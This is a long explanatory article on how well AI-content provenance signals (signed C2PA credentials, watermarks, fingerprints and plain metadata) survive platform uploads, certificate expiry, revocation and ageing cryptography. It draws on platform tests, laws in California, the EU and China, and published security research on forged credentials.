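# Will content provenance signals survive decades of copying, compression and platform turnover?

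## What a provenance signal is and what must hold for it to last

A provenance signal is any mark or record that lets someone check where a photograph, recording or text came from, or how it was made. The simplest signals, such as the date and camera model stored in a digital photo file, have been in use for decades. Generative AI prompted newer ones: signed records of a file's history, and imperceptible patterns that AI companies put into images, audio and text. Since August 2026, EU law has required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce. None of these newer signals has existed for decades, so any judgement about how long they will last must rely on short-term measurements, the design of each signal and how older systems have fared.

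Suppose that in September 2026 someone asks ChatGPT for a photograph of a flooded market square and posts the result without mentioning ChatGPT. In 2056, a historian studying the floods of the 2020s finds a copy in a folder saved from a social network that has since closed. She wants to know whether a camera took it.

In 2026 she could have found out in a minute. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), pictures made with ChatGPT have carried two signals since May 2026: a signed record inside the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. Anyone can upload a picture to a public page that checks for both. A sample reply in OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide gives the issuer of the record, the model and the time of generation to the second (18:34:12 on 27 July 2026).

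Thirty years later, if her copy is bit for bit the file that OpenAI delivered, it still contains the signed record, but she needs software that reads the format and a reason to trust whoever signed it. If the network compressed the picture again, the record is probably gone. The watermark may still be in the pixels, but only a matching detector can find it, and somebody would have had to keep one working. If every check finds nothing, she still can't rule out that the picture is a photograph.

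### Four families of signal

The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available methods into metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. It also separates signed metadata from unsigned. These two age very differently, so it is easier to count them as separate families, which makes four.

Plain metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date, camera, author, caption or an "AI-generated" tag. Cameras write it in a format called Exif, and news agencies use one called IPTC. Anyone can read, erase or rewrite it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the capture date of a real photograph so that a current event passes for an old one, and nothing in the file reveals the change. This is a problem for historians, who often care about the date more than anything else.

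Signed credentials add cryptography to the note. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, and its record is called a content credential or, technically, a manifest. Three tools do the work:

- A hash is a short string of digits computed from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. A credential contains a hash of the content, which ties it to the exact bytes of one file (a hard binding).
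- A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes the signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the record has not changed since.
- A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named organisation. It has an expiry date. A verifier accepts it if the issuer, or the issuer's own issuer, is on the verifier's trust list.

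To validate a credential, software checks that the file contains one, that the signature leads back to the trust list, and that the hash matches. If all three checks pass, the signer is known and the file is unaltered, but the signer may still have recorded something false.

Watermarks exist largely because of lossy compression. JPEG pictures, MP3 recordings and nearly all online video save space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Opening such a file and saving it again (re-encoding) discards a little more. The picture looks the same, but its bytes are different, so the hash no longer matches. A watermark sits in the content itself, as slight changes to pixels or sound or as a statistical pattern in a text's choice of words, and designers try to make it strong enough to survive re-encoding. A matching detector reads the watermark, whose payload (the information it carries) is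 often only a reference number for a fuller record kept elsewhere. Some detectors are public, while others are open only to licensed partners or a company's own staff.

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a simplified version of the picture or sound, so that a slightly edited copy gives the same code or a close one. The owner stores the code in a registry and adds nothing to the file. Someone with a stray copy can later compute its code and search the registry for a match. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. Nobody can strip a fingerprint from the file, but without the registry the code can't identify a copy. Different pictures can also produce matching codes, which is why Young and colleagues want a person to review each possible match.

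Companies increasingly combine credentials, watermarks and fingerprints. A watermark or fingerprint can serve as a soft binding, a way of finding a credential again after it has been separated from the file. Young and colleagues considered a picture that started out with a credential, a watermark and a registered fingerprint, and listed 60 combinations of results a checker could see. Only 20 justified high confidence, and all of them required the credential's hash to match the file exactly. A watermark found in a re-encoded copy can still lead to the right credential, and after thirty years of copying that may be the best result available. By their standard, though, it is a low-confidence result, suitable for forensic specialists but not for display to the public.

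### Five conditions

For the historian to learn anything from a signal in 2056, five things have to be true together:

1. Someone applied a mark, or registered a fingerprint, in the first place.
2. The mark is still in this copy.
3. The reader can get hold of a verifier or detector, and any key it needs.
4. The cryptography and the trust list still hold.
5. The reader can interpret the result.

The families do not depend equally on all five conditions. For example, plain metadata uses no cryptography, so it cannot fail that way. A fingerprint cannot be stripped from a copy, although heavy editing can change the content so much that the fingerprint no longer matches.

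Most research on robustness concerns the second condition. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, give it a useful definition. They take the changes a file is likely to undergo on its actual route (cropping, recompression, reposting) and define durability as

D = Pr(signal readable after the changes | signal readable before them).

A durability of 0.9 means that a signal readable at the start should still be readable after 90% of the changes typical of that route. The definition assumes that a signal existed and that somebody can read it. Jia and colleagues warn that survival is not enough if the signal has no trusted issuer, supports only an ambiguous claim or raises too many false alarms.

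The third and fourth conditions require upkeep. Detectors run on servers that someone must maintain, and certificates expire. A credential made without a trusted time-stamp (a signed statement that the data existed at a certain moment) becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires (C2PA, 2025).

The fifth is easy to overlook because a successful check feels like an answer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on realistic AI images, points out that a recovered credential or watermark is evidence about how a file was produced, and that the event shown and the caption still need separate confirmation. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, promotional material has sometimes encouraged people to infer more from a credential than the standard provides. Results can also cast undue doubt on a genuine photograph. Young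 and colleagues imagine someone making one trivial change to such a photograph with an AI tool. A checker that reads only the watermark then reports the whole picture as AI-generated or modified. Signals can also disagree, as in OpenAI's sample reply, where the credential is present and the watermark is "not_detected". A reader in 2056 would need to know that this can happen and roughly what could cause it.

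Because all five conditions have to hold, modest losses multiply. If each holds for 90% of files, and independently of the others, the share of files that pass all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. To keep 90% of files readable, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured all five over decades, and independence is a simplification. The closure of one company could remove a detector, a registry and the instructions for both on the same day. If failures pile up on the same files, the total can be as high as 90%; if they always fall on different files, it drops to 50%. In no case can the total be higher than the weakest condition allows. A watermark that survives every copy is no help with pictures that never had one, and the first condition is already failing on a large scale.

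### What nobody marked

The largest group of unmarked content is nearly everything people made before the 2020s. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the first consumer camera to sign its pictures was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023. Photography was almost two centuries old by then. Signing is still optional and most cameras cannot do it, though a Californian law will require manufacturers to offer provenance data as an option on new recording devices from 2028. An archive can sign its scan of a 1950 print today, and that may be worth doing, but the signature only authenticates the archive's own account of the print and cannot supply a record from 1950.

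The next group is early machine output. OpenAI began attaching credentials to its pictures in 2024, but added the SynthID watermark only in May 2026. It extended watermarking to audio that July and announced an extension to text in the EU in October. By then the public had been using ChatGPT for almost four years. Anthropic's text watermark covers only models launched on or after 2 August 2026, according to *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*, a page by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Text from older Claude models therefore lacks the watermark, no matter when it was generated.

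Provenance marks were somewhat more common in images than in text. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made at least two images with each of 50 popular generators, then searched the files, the documentation and any available code for machine-readable marks. They found marks in 19 systems (38%), though in five of those only some of the images were marked. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, as did eleven of the other 40 systems, most of which were small apps and websites built on another company's model. The most common mark, found in 12 systems, was plain or signed metadata, which is also the easiest kind to lose. The true figure may have been somewhat higher, because the researchers would have missed any undocumented watermark without a public detector. They also did the study before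 the EU duty applied, and the large companies have added marks since.

Some of the gap comes from users' choices. People who run an open model on their own computers can control whether its images are marked. The documentation of InvokeAI, an open-source image program, encourages users to activate its invisible watermark if they plan to share their pictures online, but also mentions reports that it degrades image quality. Many users will have left it off. Commercial products can give users less control. Google lets Gemini users remove the visible label from a picture, but Search Engine Journal reports that the invisible watermark and the credential stay in the file.

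EU law closes part of the gap from now on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out the dates. Companies that offer generative AI systems in the EU have had to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before that day had until 2 December to comply. A picture that an existing system produced in September or October 2026 may therefore lack a mark quite lawfully. As for older material, the guidelines are explicit that nothing generated before 2 August needs a mark retroactively. The Commission encourages people who hold old, unlabelled deepfakes to label them, but does not expect them to go through existing databases to do it. (The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the law means.)

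Even new output will not all be marked. The Commission interprets the marking duty as excluding source code, single words and image captions, spelling and grammar corrections, and AI translations of existing text. The duty applies to finished systems, including open-source ones, but not to bare models that others download and build on. The Commission asks the publishers of such models to build marking in, but they can decline. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply.

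### Why a missing mark proves nothing

OpenAI lists several reasons its checker might find no signal in a picture made with OpenAI's tools. Someone may have stripped or tampered with the metadata, the watermark may have degraded, or the picture may come from an older model or predate the signals. The checker also does not look for pictures from other companies' models. A historian must also consider that a camera may have taken the picture and there was never a signal to find.

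Finding no mark on a picture can shift the odds a little. If half the pictures in her folder are AI-made, and checks find a usable mark on 59% of those and on none of the photographs, then 29% of the unmarked pictures are still AI-made. If we replace the first of the five 90% figures with the 38% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, checks find usable marks on only about 25% of the AI pictures. In that case, 43% of the unmarked pictures are AI-made, compared with 50% of the whole folder before she checked. This calculation depends on knowing how many AI pictures of that year, on that network, had marks to begin with. A count of generators is a rough substitute, because a few large companies may account for most of the pictures.

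The same gap can harm genuine material. Young and colleagues expect that as credentials become common, people may grow suspicious of anything without one, such as footage of human rights abuses that ordinary citizens film with whatever device they have. Such footage from 2026 will often reach 2056 without a credential or watermark, as will many fakes.

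## What platforms do to metadata when a file is uploaded

Social networks and messaging apps make new copies of the pictures they receive and often leave out the metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths as the points where credentials disappear. A picture can therefore lose its credentials within seconds of publication, long before a certificate expires.

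A genuine photograph illustrates the process well, because it can carry every kind of metadata at once. Suppose that a press photographer really did stand in a flooded market square in September 2026, with a camera that signs its pictures. Her file contains three records beside the pixels:

- Exif data, which the camera wrote: the date, the exposure, the camera model and perhaps the GPS position.
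- IPTC fields, which she filled in at her desk: a caption, her name and a copyright notice. Modern software usually stores these in a container called XMP.
- A C2PA manifest, which the camera signed and her editing program updated.

### One photograph, step by step

She posts the picture on a social network. Details differ between companies, but a typical upload goes like this:

1. The app on her phone may shrink the picture before sending it. If it does, some of the records may never leave the phone.
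2. The network's server receives the file. If the app sent the original, all three records are still there, and the company can read them and copy what it wants into its own database.
3. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixel values. The grid has no place for a caption or a signature, so all three records stay behind in the uploaded file.
4. The software resizes the grid and encodes it several times, for example as a thumbnail, a phone version and a large version. Each is a new file. It contains Exif or IPTC data only if the company's engineers have set the software to copy them across.
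5. The network sends each viewer the version that suits the screen. Viewers normally never receive the file she uploaded.
6. A viewer saves the picture, takes a screenshot or forwards it. A saved copy is usually one of the versions from step 4. A screenshot is a new picture of the display, and the date in its metadata is the date of the screenshot. Forwarding through another app can start the whole process again.

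Most of the loss happens between steps 3 and 4. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (Simmons and Winograd, 2024) describes the same process for video, using the example of a television news clip. The platform converts the clip to its own frame rates, resolutions, bitrates and file formats, and may cut it to fit a maximum size. If someone recorded the broadcast from a television's HDMI connection, the clip had no manifest even before the upload, because the cable carries only picture and sound.

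Plain metadata fields are easier to preserve through re-encoding than signed ones. Software can copy the photographer's caption into each new version, and the caption remains as trustworthy as it was. If the software copies a signed manifest, the manifest's hard binding no longer matches the file. To keep a valid credential on the new version, the platform has to record the re-encoding in an updated manifest and sign it. Simmons and Winograd point out that the C2PA standard allows this, but only if the software making the change supports the standard. They work for Verance, which sells watermarks, so they have an interest in the weaknesses of metadata, but the mismatch can be confirmed without relying on them.

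### Why platforms remove it

Privacy is the best reason for platforms to remove metadata. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, notes that a photograph's metadata may include the exact place it was taken. A person who posts a picture of their children at home probably doesn't want to publish the coordinates. Credentials can also contain locations and details about the creator, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*.

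*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. If the software has put her details into the credential, a platform that preserves the credential could expose her.

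This is a reason to remove some fields, but not all of them. A platform could delete the GPS position and keep the date, the caption and the note that a camera took the picture. That is easy with plain metadata but harder with credentials, because the C2PA standard allows software to redact only some kinds of statement.

Metadata also increases file size, which matters mostly for small versions of an image. Thirty kilobytes of metadata add less than 1% to a four-megabyte photograph but double the size of a thirty-kilobyte thumbnail, and a large network delivers enormous numbers of thumbnails.

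The third reason is inertia. Image software that discards metadata by default will keep doing so until someone changes it. Brendan Quinn, who runs the International Press Telecommunications Council (the body behind the IPTC fields), believes that the platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, is more open to the possibility that there are real technical obstacles, but wants companies to name them so that others can help. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much work a given company would face, though TikTok's recent practice, described below, suggests that the obstacles can be overcome.

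### Thirty years of captions

Exif and IPTC fields both date from the 1990s, so they offer the longest record of how long metadata lasts. Ordinary software can still open a JPEG from the late 1990s and display its date and caption, as long as nobody has re-saved the file without them.

Photographers have also had a commercial reason to maintain these fields, because the credit and copyright notice identify whom a buyer should pay. That was not enough to make platforms preserve them, and in 2026 Young and colleagues still list the removal of metadata by some social media sites among the method's main weaknesses. Platforms became interested in the fields because of AI. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Meta now read IPTC fields to label AI images.

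Three decades of metadata losses are harder to measure. A count of web images that still have a credit line wouldn't show how many credits platforms erased, because an empty field may also mean that nobody ever typed one. Companies that sell watermarks or image tracking would also benefit from a low figure. A fairer method is to upload a file, download it and compare the two copies. Recent tests have come close to this, though with small numbers of AI-generated files rather than ordinary photographs.

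### Reading a record and passing it on

A platform that finds a provenance record in an uploaded file can show a label beside the post. It can also keep the record in the copies it delivers. The label helps people who see the post on that platform, but it is part of the web page and isn't saved with the picture, so a historian with a saved copy needs the record in the file.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested one video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The newspaper checked that the file had a content credential naming OpenAI as the issuer, then posted the clip to eight social platforms with the default settings. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was artificial, in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip is a very small sample, but all eight platforms failed, including several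 whose owners (Google, Meta and Microsoft) sat on the steering committee of the coalition that publishes the credential standard.

Other tests have focused on labels. In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, put up 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

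In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Four of the five platforms had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rates, at 67% each, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

The IPTC looked at these results and found that the companies' methods for writing and reading AI labels were partly incompatible. Meta AI marked its pictures with a plain IPTC field called Digital Source Type. OpenAI and Google used the same vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA manifest, and they followed different versions of the C2PA specification. When images were uploaded, Instagram seemed to check the plain field and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked both but couldn't interpret Google's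 version. The IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places, so that a platform that checks only one could still find it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test by a group that includes the researchers who counted marks in 50 image generators. The group asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left 17 files, 15 of them with machine-readable marks. On 21 September the group posted all the files publicly on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, using empty accounts. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The group then downloaded what it could and looked for the marks again.

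| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | AI posts labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | C2PA record in the downloaded copy, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | None reported (videos only) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | Yes, from TikTok's own labels |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | On some videos |
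| X | – | 7 of 17 (41%) | None reported (images only) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – | – |

The two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different tools and the second was small, but Instagram's change is too large to ignore. Instagram labelled all eleven of the September files that had a valid C2PA credential, so it has probably started reading C2PA or an equivalent signal since the spring. TikTok labelled seven of the eleven, but neither of the two from OpenAI.

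Downloaded copies had lost most of their original metadata and credentials, on Instagram as elsewhere. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect did survive, which suggests that watermarks can survive a single upload. The researchers could test only copies that each platform lets people download. For YouTube, they had to use its creator tools, so an ordinary viewer's copy might differ.

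TikTok was the exception. When it labels a post as AI-generated, it also writes that information into the downloadable file, both as plain metadata and as a C2PA credential. TikTok promised to do this in 2024, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024), and it joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. The new record helps later readers, but it contains TikTok's conclusion about the file and may omit the original generator's details. Files that TikTok fails to label, seven of the 17 in this test, presumably get no record at all.

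If one platform strips a picture's metadata, later platforms cannot recover it from the file. If half of all platforms preserved metadata, and each picture passed through three of them at random, about one picture in eight would arrive with its metadata. A registry may still hold a copy of a lost manifest.

### Legal duties to preserve provenance

California law requires large platforms to preserve provenance data from 1 January 2027. SB 942, passed in 2024 and in force since August 2026, requires AI companies to put hidden marks in images, video and audio. AB 853, from 2025, added duties for large platforms and camera makers. On 30 September 2026, the governor signed two amendments, AB 2713 and SB 1000, which changed the details of these rules.

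Under the final wording, as shown on the bill-tracking page GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must detect provenance data in the content it distributes, tell users whether the data identify the content as AI-generated or camera-made, and let them inspect the data. To the extent technically feasible, it must also not "knowingly strip" such data or a digital signature from uploads, downloads or content it distributes. The mention of downloads is new and may be the most valuable part of the law for saved copies. Each breach can cost $5,000, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

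The law leaves a good deal out:

- Small platforms and many private messages. The text of SB 1000, as published by CalMatters (2026), limits the duty to platforms with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts only if people can send content to more than 100 users at once. An app with very large groups may well qualify, but one that allows only small groups does not.
- Names. The protected data must not be reasonably traceable to a particular user. Our photographer's camera model would qualify, but her plain IPTC credit line probably would not.
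- Screenshots. The viewer's own phone makes the new file, so the platform has stripped nothing.
- Validity. A platform could copy an old manifest into a re-encoded picture and argue that it had preserved the data, even though the hash no longer matches. The platform section does not mention signing a new one.
- Time. The same section sets no period for which a platform must keep the uploaded original or its records.

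Copyright concerns also shaped the law. Under AB 853, a platform could have met the inspection duty by letting users download the content with its provenance data attached. According to the committee's analysis, copyright owners privately worried about piracy. The amended law instead allows users to download the provenance data alone, in a format that is difficult to attach to unrelated content. The format requirement is a sensible protection against forgery, but anyone who downloads the data separately has to keep two files together for decades.

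EU law puts less pressure on platforms. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter, explains that the August 2026 transparency rules concern the creation of content and only encourage social networks to preserve other companies' labels. Separate EU election guidelines recommend that very large platforms keep labels when users reshare content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite this recommendation because most of the downloads in their test did not meet it.

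China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies. AI companies must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for it, show users a notice, and add their own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. This comes closer than the EU rules to requiring platforms to pass information on. However, the required hidden label is plain metadata, which anyone can erase, and the measures only encourage watermarks. They also forbid only malicious removal of labels, which describes forgery much better than it describes a user taking a screenshot or a foreign platform compressing a file.

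Chinese labels also work poorly outside China. In the September test, files from the Chinese tools Kling and HappyHorse had a metadata field marked "AIGC", and the public C2PA checker returned an error for them. The four platforms labelled only 4 of the 11 uploads of these files.

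## Signed content credentials and whether they can be verified decades later

Platforms mostly damage copies, so a press photographer who keeps her original file still has its credential intact. If nobody re-saves that file, every byte will be the same in 2056. But by then its certificates will have expired, the trust list will have changed, and the signature algorithm may no longer be secure.

C2PA wrote in an early version of its specification that manifests "can be validated indefinitely". In version 2.3, published in January, C2PA (2026) claims only that signatures, "when combined with trusted time-stamps, can undergo the validation process indefinitely", which does not mean that they will pass. Yet just below that sentence, C2PA gives the example of a photograph from a C2PA camera and concludes that its manifest "would remain valid indefinitely", although the example includes no time-stamp.

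### How the camera and the editing program build the record

When the photographer pressed the shutter, her camera made a manifest in five steps:

1. It wrote a set of short statements, called assertions. They record that the camera created the picture, which model it was and when, and they can include a thumbnail.
2. It computed a hash of the file and stored it in one more assertion, the hard binding. The hash skips the part of the file where the manifest will go, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.
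3. It listed the assertions in a document called the claim, with a hash of each one. The claim separates statements that the signer answers for from statements that came from elsewhere, such as a caption somebody typed.
4. It signed the claim with its private key and attached its certificate, along with those of any intermediate issuers. The top issuer's certificate stays out of the file, since a verifier should already have it on the trust list. The camera could also attach a dated statement from the issuer that its certificate was in good standing.
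5. It sent a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority. The authority returned a signed token with that hash and the current time, in a format called RFC 3161 that dates from 2001. The authority never saw the picture.

The fifth step is a recommendation, and a camera without a connection has to skip it.

Later she cropped the picture. Her editing program wrote a second manifest with its own assertions, signature and hash of the cropped picture. It also copied the camera's manifest into the new file, checked it, and recorded a hash of it and the result of the check. The crop changed the picture, so the camera's hard binding no longer matches, and only the newest manifest can be used to verify the current file. The older manifest is still useful as a record of the picture's history.

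### What a verifier checks

A verifier starts with the newest manifest. It looks for a valid time-stamp, then checks the trust list, the signature and the hard binding. It also compares every assertion with its hash in the claim.

The specification defines two levels of successful validation. A manifest is Valid if its signature is correct, the signer signed it while the certificate was in force, and the verifier has found no revocation. It is Trusted if the certificate also traces back to the trust list. A Valid manifest may therefore come from a signer nobody has vetted.

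Changing a single byte of the picture breaks the hard binding. C2PA recommends the hash function SHA-256, which always produces 256 bits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit in a computer's memory. The chance that an accidental change leaves the hash unchanged is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

A forger could try to hide the change by writing the new hash into the hard binding. But the claim contains a hash of the hard binding, so the forger would also have to update the claim. The signature would then no longer match the claim, and making a new signature requires the private key.

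This protection doesn't extend to the excluded parts of the file. Besides the manifest's own space, these can include ordinary metadata, which is where Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS location. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the firm Hacker Factor report changing the location in one such picture. A C2PA-certified checking tool displayed the false location and detected nothing wrong.

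Even when the hash covers the Exif data, the signer doesn't vouch for the data's accuracy. The signer vouches for a location only if it appears among the signer's own assertions. A historian in 2056 will have to check where in the file a date or place is stored before deciding how much the signature supports it.

### Year 2: the signing certificate has expired

A manifest has no expiry date of its own. *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025), a paper on signed data, points out that the certificate at best implies a limit on the manifest's lifetime. If the editing program's certificate is valid for one year from September 2026, it will have expired by 2028, and the result of verification will then depend on the time-stamp.

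If the file contains a token from September 2026, the verifier uses that date instead of today's. The certificate was in force then, so the file passes. Without a token, the verifier uses today's date and rejects the file. The signing software can also record its own signing time, but the verifier does not use it to decide whether the certificate was in force, because a dishonest signer could enter any date.

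Signed credentials without a time-stamp are already failing verification. Golaszewski's team cites an image from a C2PA pilot at the Arizona Secretary of State's office. The image passed in January 2025 but failed a year later in two widely used tools, though the file had not changed. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, and notes that federal law requires election officials to keep records for 22 months, longer than this image's credential remained verifiable in those tools.

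Someone can add a missing time-stamp later, which is useful for cameras that were offline, but they must do so before the signing certificate expires. If the certificate had expired before 2028, a time-stamp from 2028 would prove only that the signature existed that year, and the verifier would reject the file.

The time-stamp matters more than anything else in the file for keeping a credential verifiable past the first year or two. It is also easy to remove, because it sits outside the signed data. The authority can only stamp a signature that already exists. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed the protocol with formal methods, using mathematical models to work out what an attacker could do even if the cryptography is sound. They found that the signer and the verifier can end up with different time-stamps for the same signature. They then replaced the time-stamp in a real image, and C2PA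 verifiers displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original.

An attacker who replaces the timestamp token can make a picture look newer than it is, up to the date the certificate expires, but not older, because an honest authority stamps only the current time. A historian can therefore still conclude that the signature existed by the date shown. Removing the token does more damage, because a file that could have passed verification for decades will then fail as soon as the certificate expires.

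The team suggests including time-stamped evidence in the signed assertions. Editing also gives some protection, because the new manifest can contain a hash of the old signature block, including its token, so nobody can later swap the token without detection. The team says that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 adopted some of its suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of its concerns.

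### When a company withdraws a certificate early

An issuer can also revoke a certificate before it expires, usually because someone has stolen or misused the key. The best-known case in photography began on 27 August 2025, when Nikon (2025) released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures.

Within about a week, a photographer named Adam Horshack had shown how to make the camera sign other people's images. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black frame. The camera signed the result as if it had taken the picture, and Horshack didn't have to break any cryptography.

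Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, after nine days, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). It later emailed customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those used by honest photographers. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon as saying that the credentials on pictures already taken were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof".

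C2PA's rules are more lenient than Nikon's email. If a trusted time-stamp shows that the signature came before the revocation, a verifier can still accept it. That makes sense when someone steals a key on a known date, because signatures made before the theft are sound. In Nikon's case, the fault was there from the first day. Golaszewski's team dates the revocation to November 2025, so genuine pictures and forgeries from August and September both came before it. A rule based on dates must accept both or reject both, unless the issuer backdates the revocation.

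Months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Golaszewski's team used two certified tools to check an AI image that Horshack had signed with the camera. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other verification sites still accepted the falsified images.

Privacy is part of the explanation. To learn whether a certificate is still good, a verifier normally asks the issuer's server, and the request can reveal which file someone is examining. C2PA therefore makes the online check optional. It also forbids signing software from using the traditional alternative, a downloadable list of all revoked certificates, because such lists can be large and slow to fetch. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that lists would be better for privacy. They have a good point, since downloading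 the whole list doesn't reveal which certificate someone is checking.

The optional revocation check will cause more trouble as files age. If the issuer's server doesn't answer, the verifier records this but doesn't count it as a failure. A statement of good standing attached at signing can't reflect a fault discovered later. If an issuer closes in 2040 and nobody has saved its revocation records, a verifier may from then on accept a forgery that it would have rejected in 2030. To prevent this, an archive would have to save the records while the server is still running.

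### Year 12: the time-stamping authority's certificate has expired too

By 2038 the time-stamping authority's certificate has also expired. Under the C2PA rules, this doesn't matter as long as the time in the token falls within the certificate's validity period. The specification describes this as a special type of trust given only to time-stamping authorities. Without it, even a well-made credential would fail once the authority's certificate expired.

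The exception is safe only if the authority has destroyed its old key or still guards it. The key can still produce tokens after the authority's certificate expires, and whoever holds it can put any date in them. Someone who obtained an old key in 2038, and also had a camera whose certificate expired in 2027, could sign a new picture and date it 2026. The picture would be valid under the rules, which do not require anyone to check whether the authority's certificate was ever revoked.

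The trust list can also change. Under version 2.3, if C2PA stops trusting an issuer in 2032, it can leave the issuer on the list with an end date. Signatures time-stamped before that date still count as Trusted, and later ones do not. If C2PA deletes the entry instead, the photographer's manifest drops from Trusted to Valid, unless the verifier has another list that includes the issuer.

Keeping signed credentials verifiable has taken upkeep even in the first few years. C2PA published version 1.0 of its specification in December 2021 and provided for an official trust list in January 2024, but it says the list in use until 2025 was an unofficial one it maintained internally. In May 2025, version 2.2 restricted the official list to certificates with a new purpose code. Certificates issued before the code existed lack it, so verifiers can give their signatures, including those on pictures from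 2023, the Trusted grade only by using a separate, older list that somebody has to maintain.

A reader in 2056 can get around this if the old lists survive. The specification recommends that verifiers let users add issuers they choose. The picture file doesn't include the top issuer's certificate, so someone must have kept it elsewhere, along with a reliable record that C2PA accepted it in 2026.

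### Year 30: the algorithms may be broken

The credential relies on two kinds of mathematics, hashes and signatures, and they fail in different ways.

The first weakness found in a hash function is usually that someone can produce collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. A forger could then create a harmless picture and a damaging one that share a hash, get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. Altering the photographer's existing picture would be much harder, because the forger would need to make a file that matches a hash fixed in 2026.

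MD5 and SHA-1 show how long a hash function can take to weaken. MD5 appeared in 1992, and researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang announced collisions in 2004. Four years later another group used MD5 collisions to make a false issuer certificate that web browsers accepted. SHA-1 appeared in 1995. Wang and colleagues published a theoretical attack in 2005, and a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced the first public collision in 2017. The US standards agency NIST has asked users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

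MD5 lasted 12 years before its first collisions and SHA-1 lasted 22. SHA-256 dates from the early 2000s and is already older than either was when its first collisions were found. Two cases are a poor basis for predicting a third, but they show that warnings can come early. SHA-1's users had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the real one. Two decades after MD5's first collisions, it was still impractical to find a second file with the same MD5 hash as a given one, so a photograph whose hash is reliably dated to before the first collisions could remain well protected for a long time afterwards.

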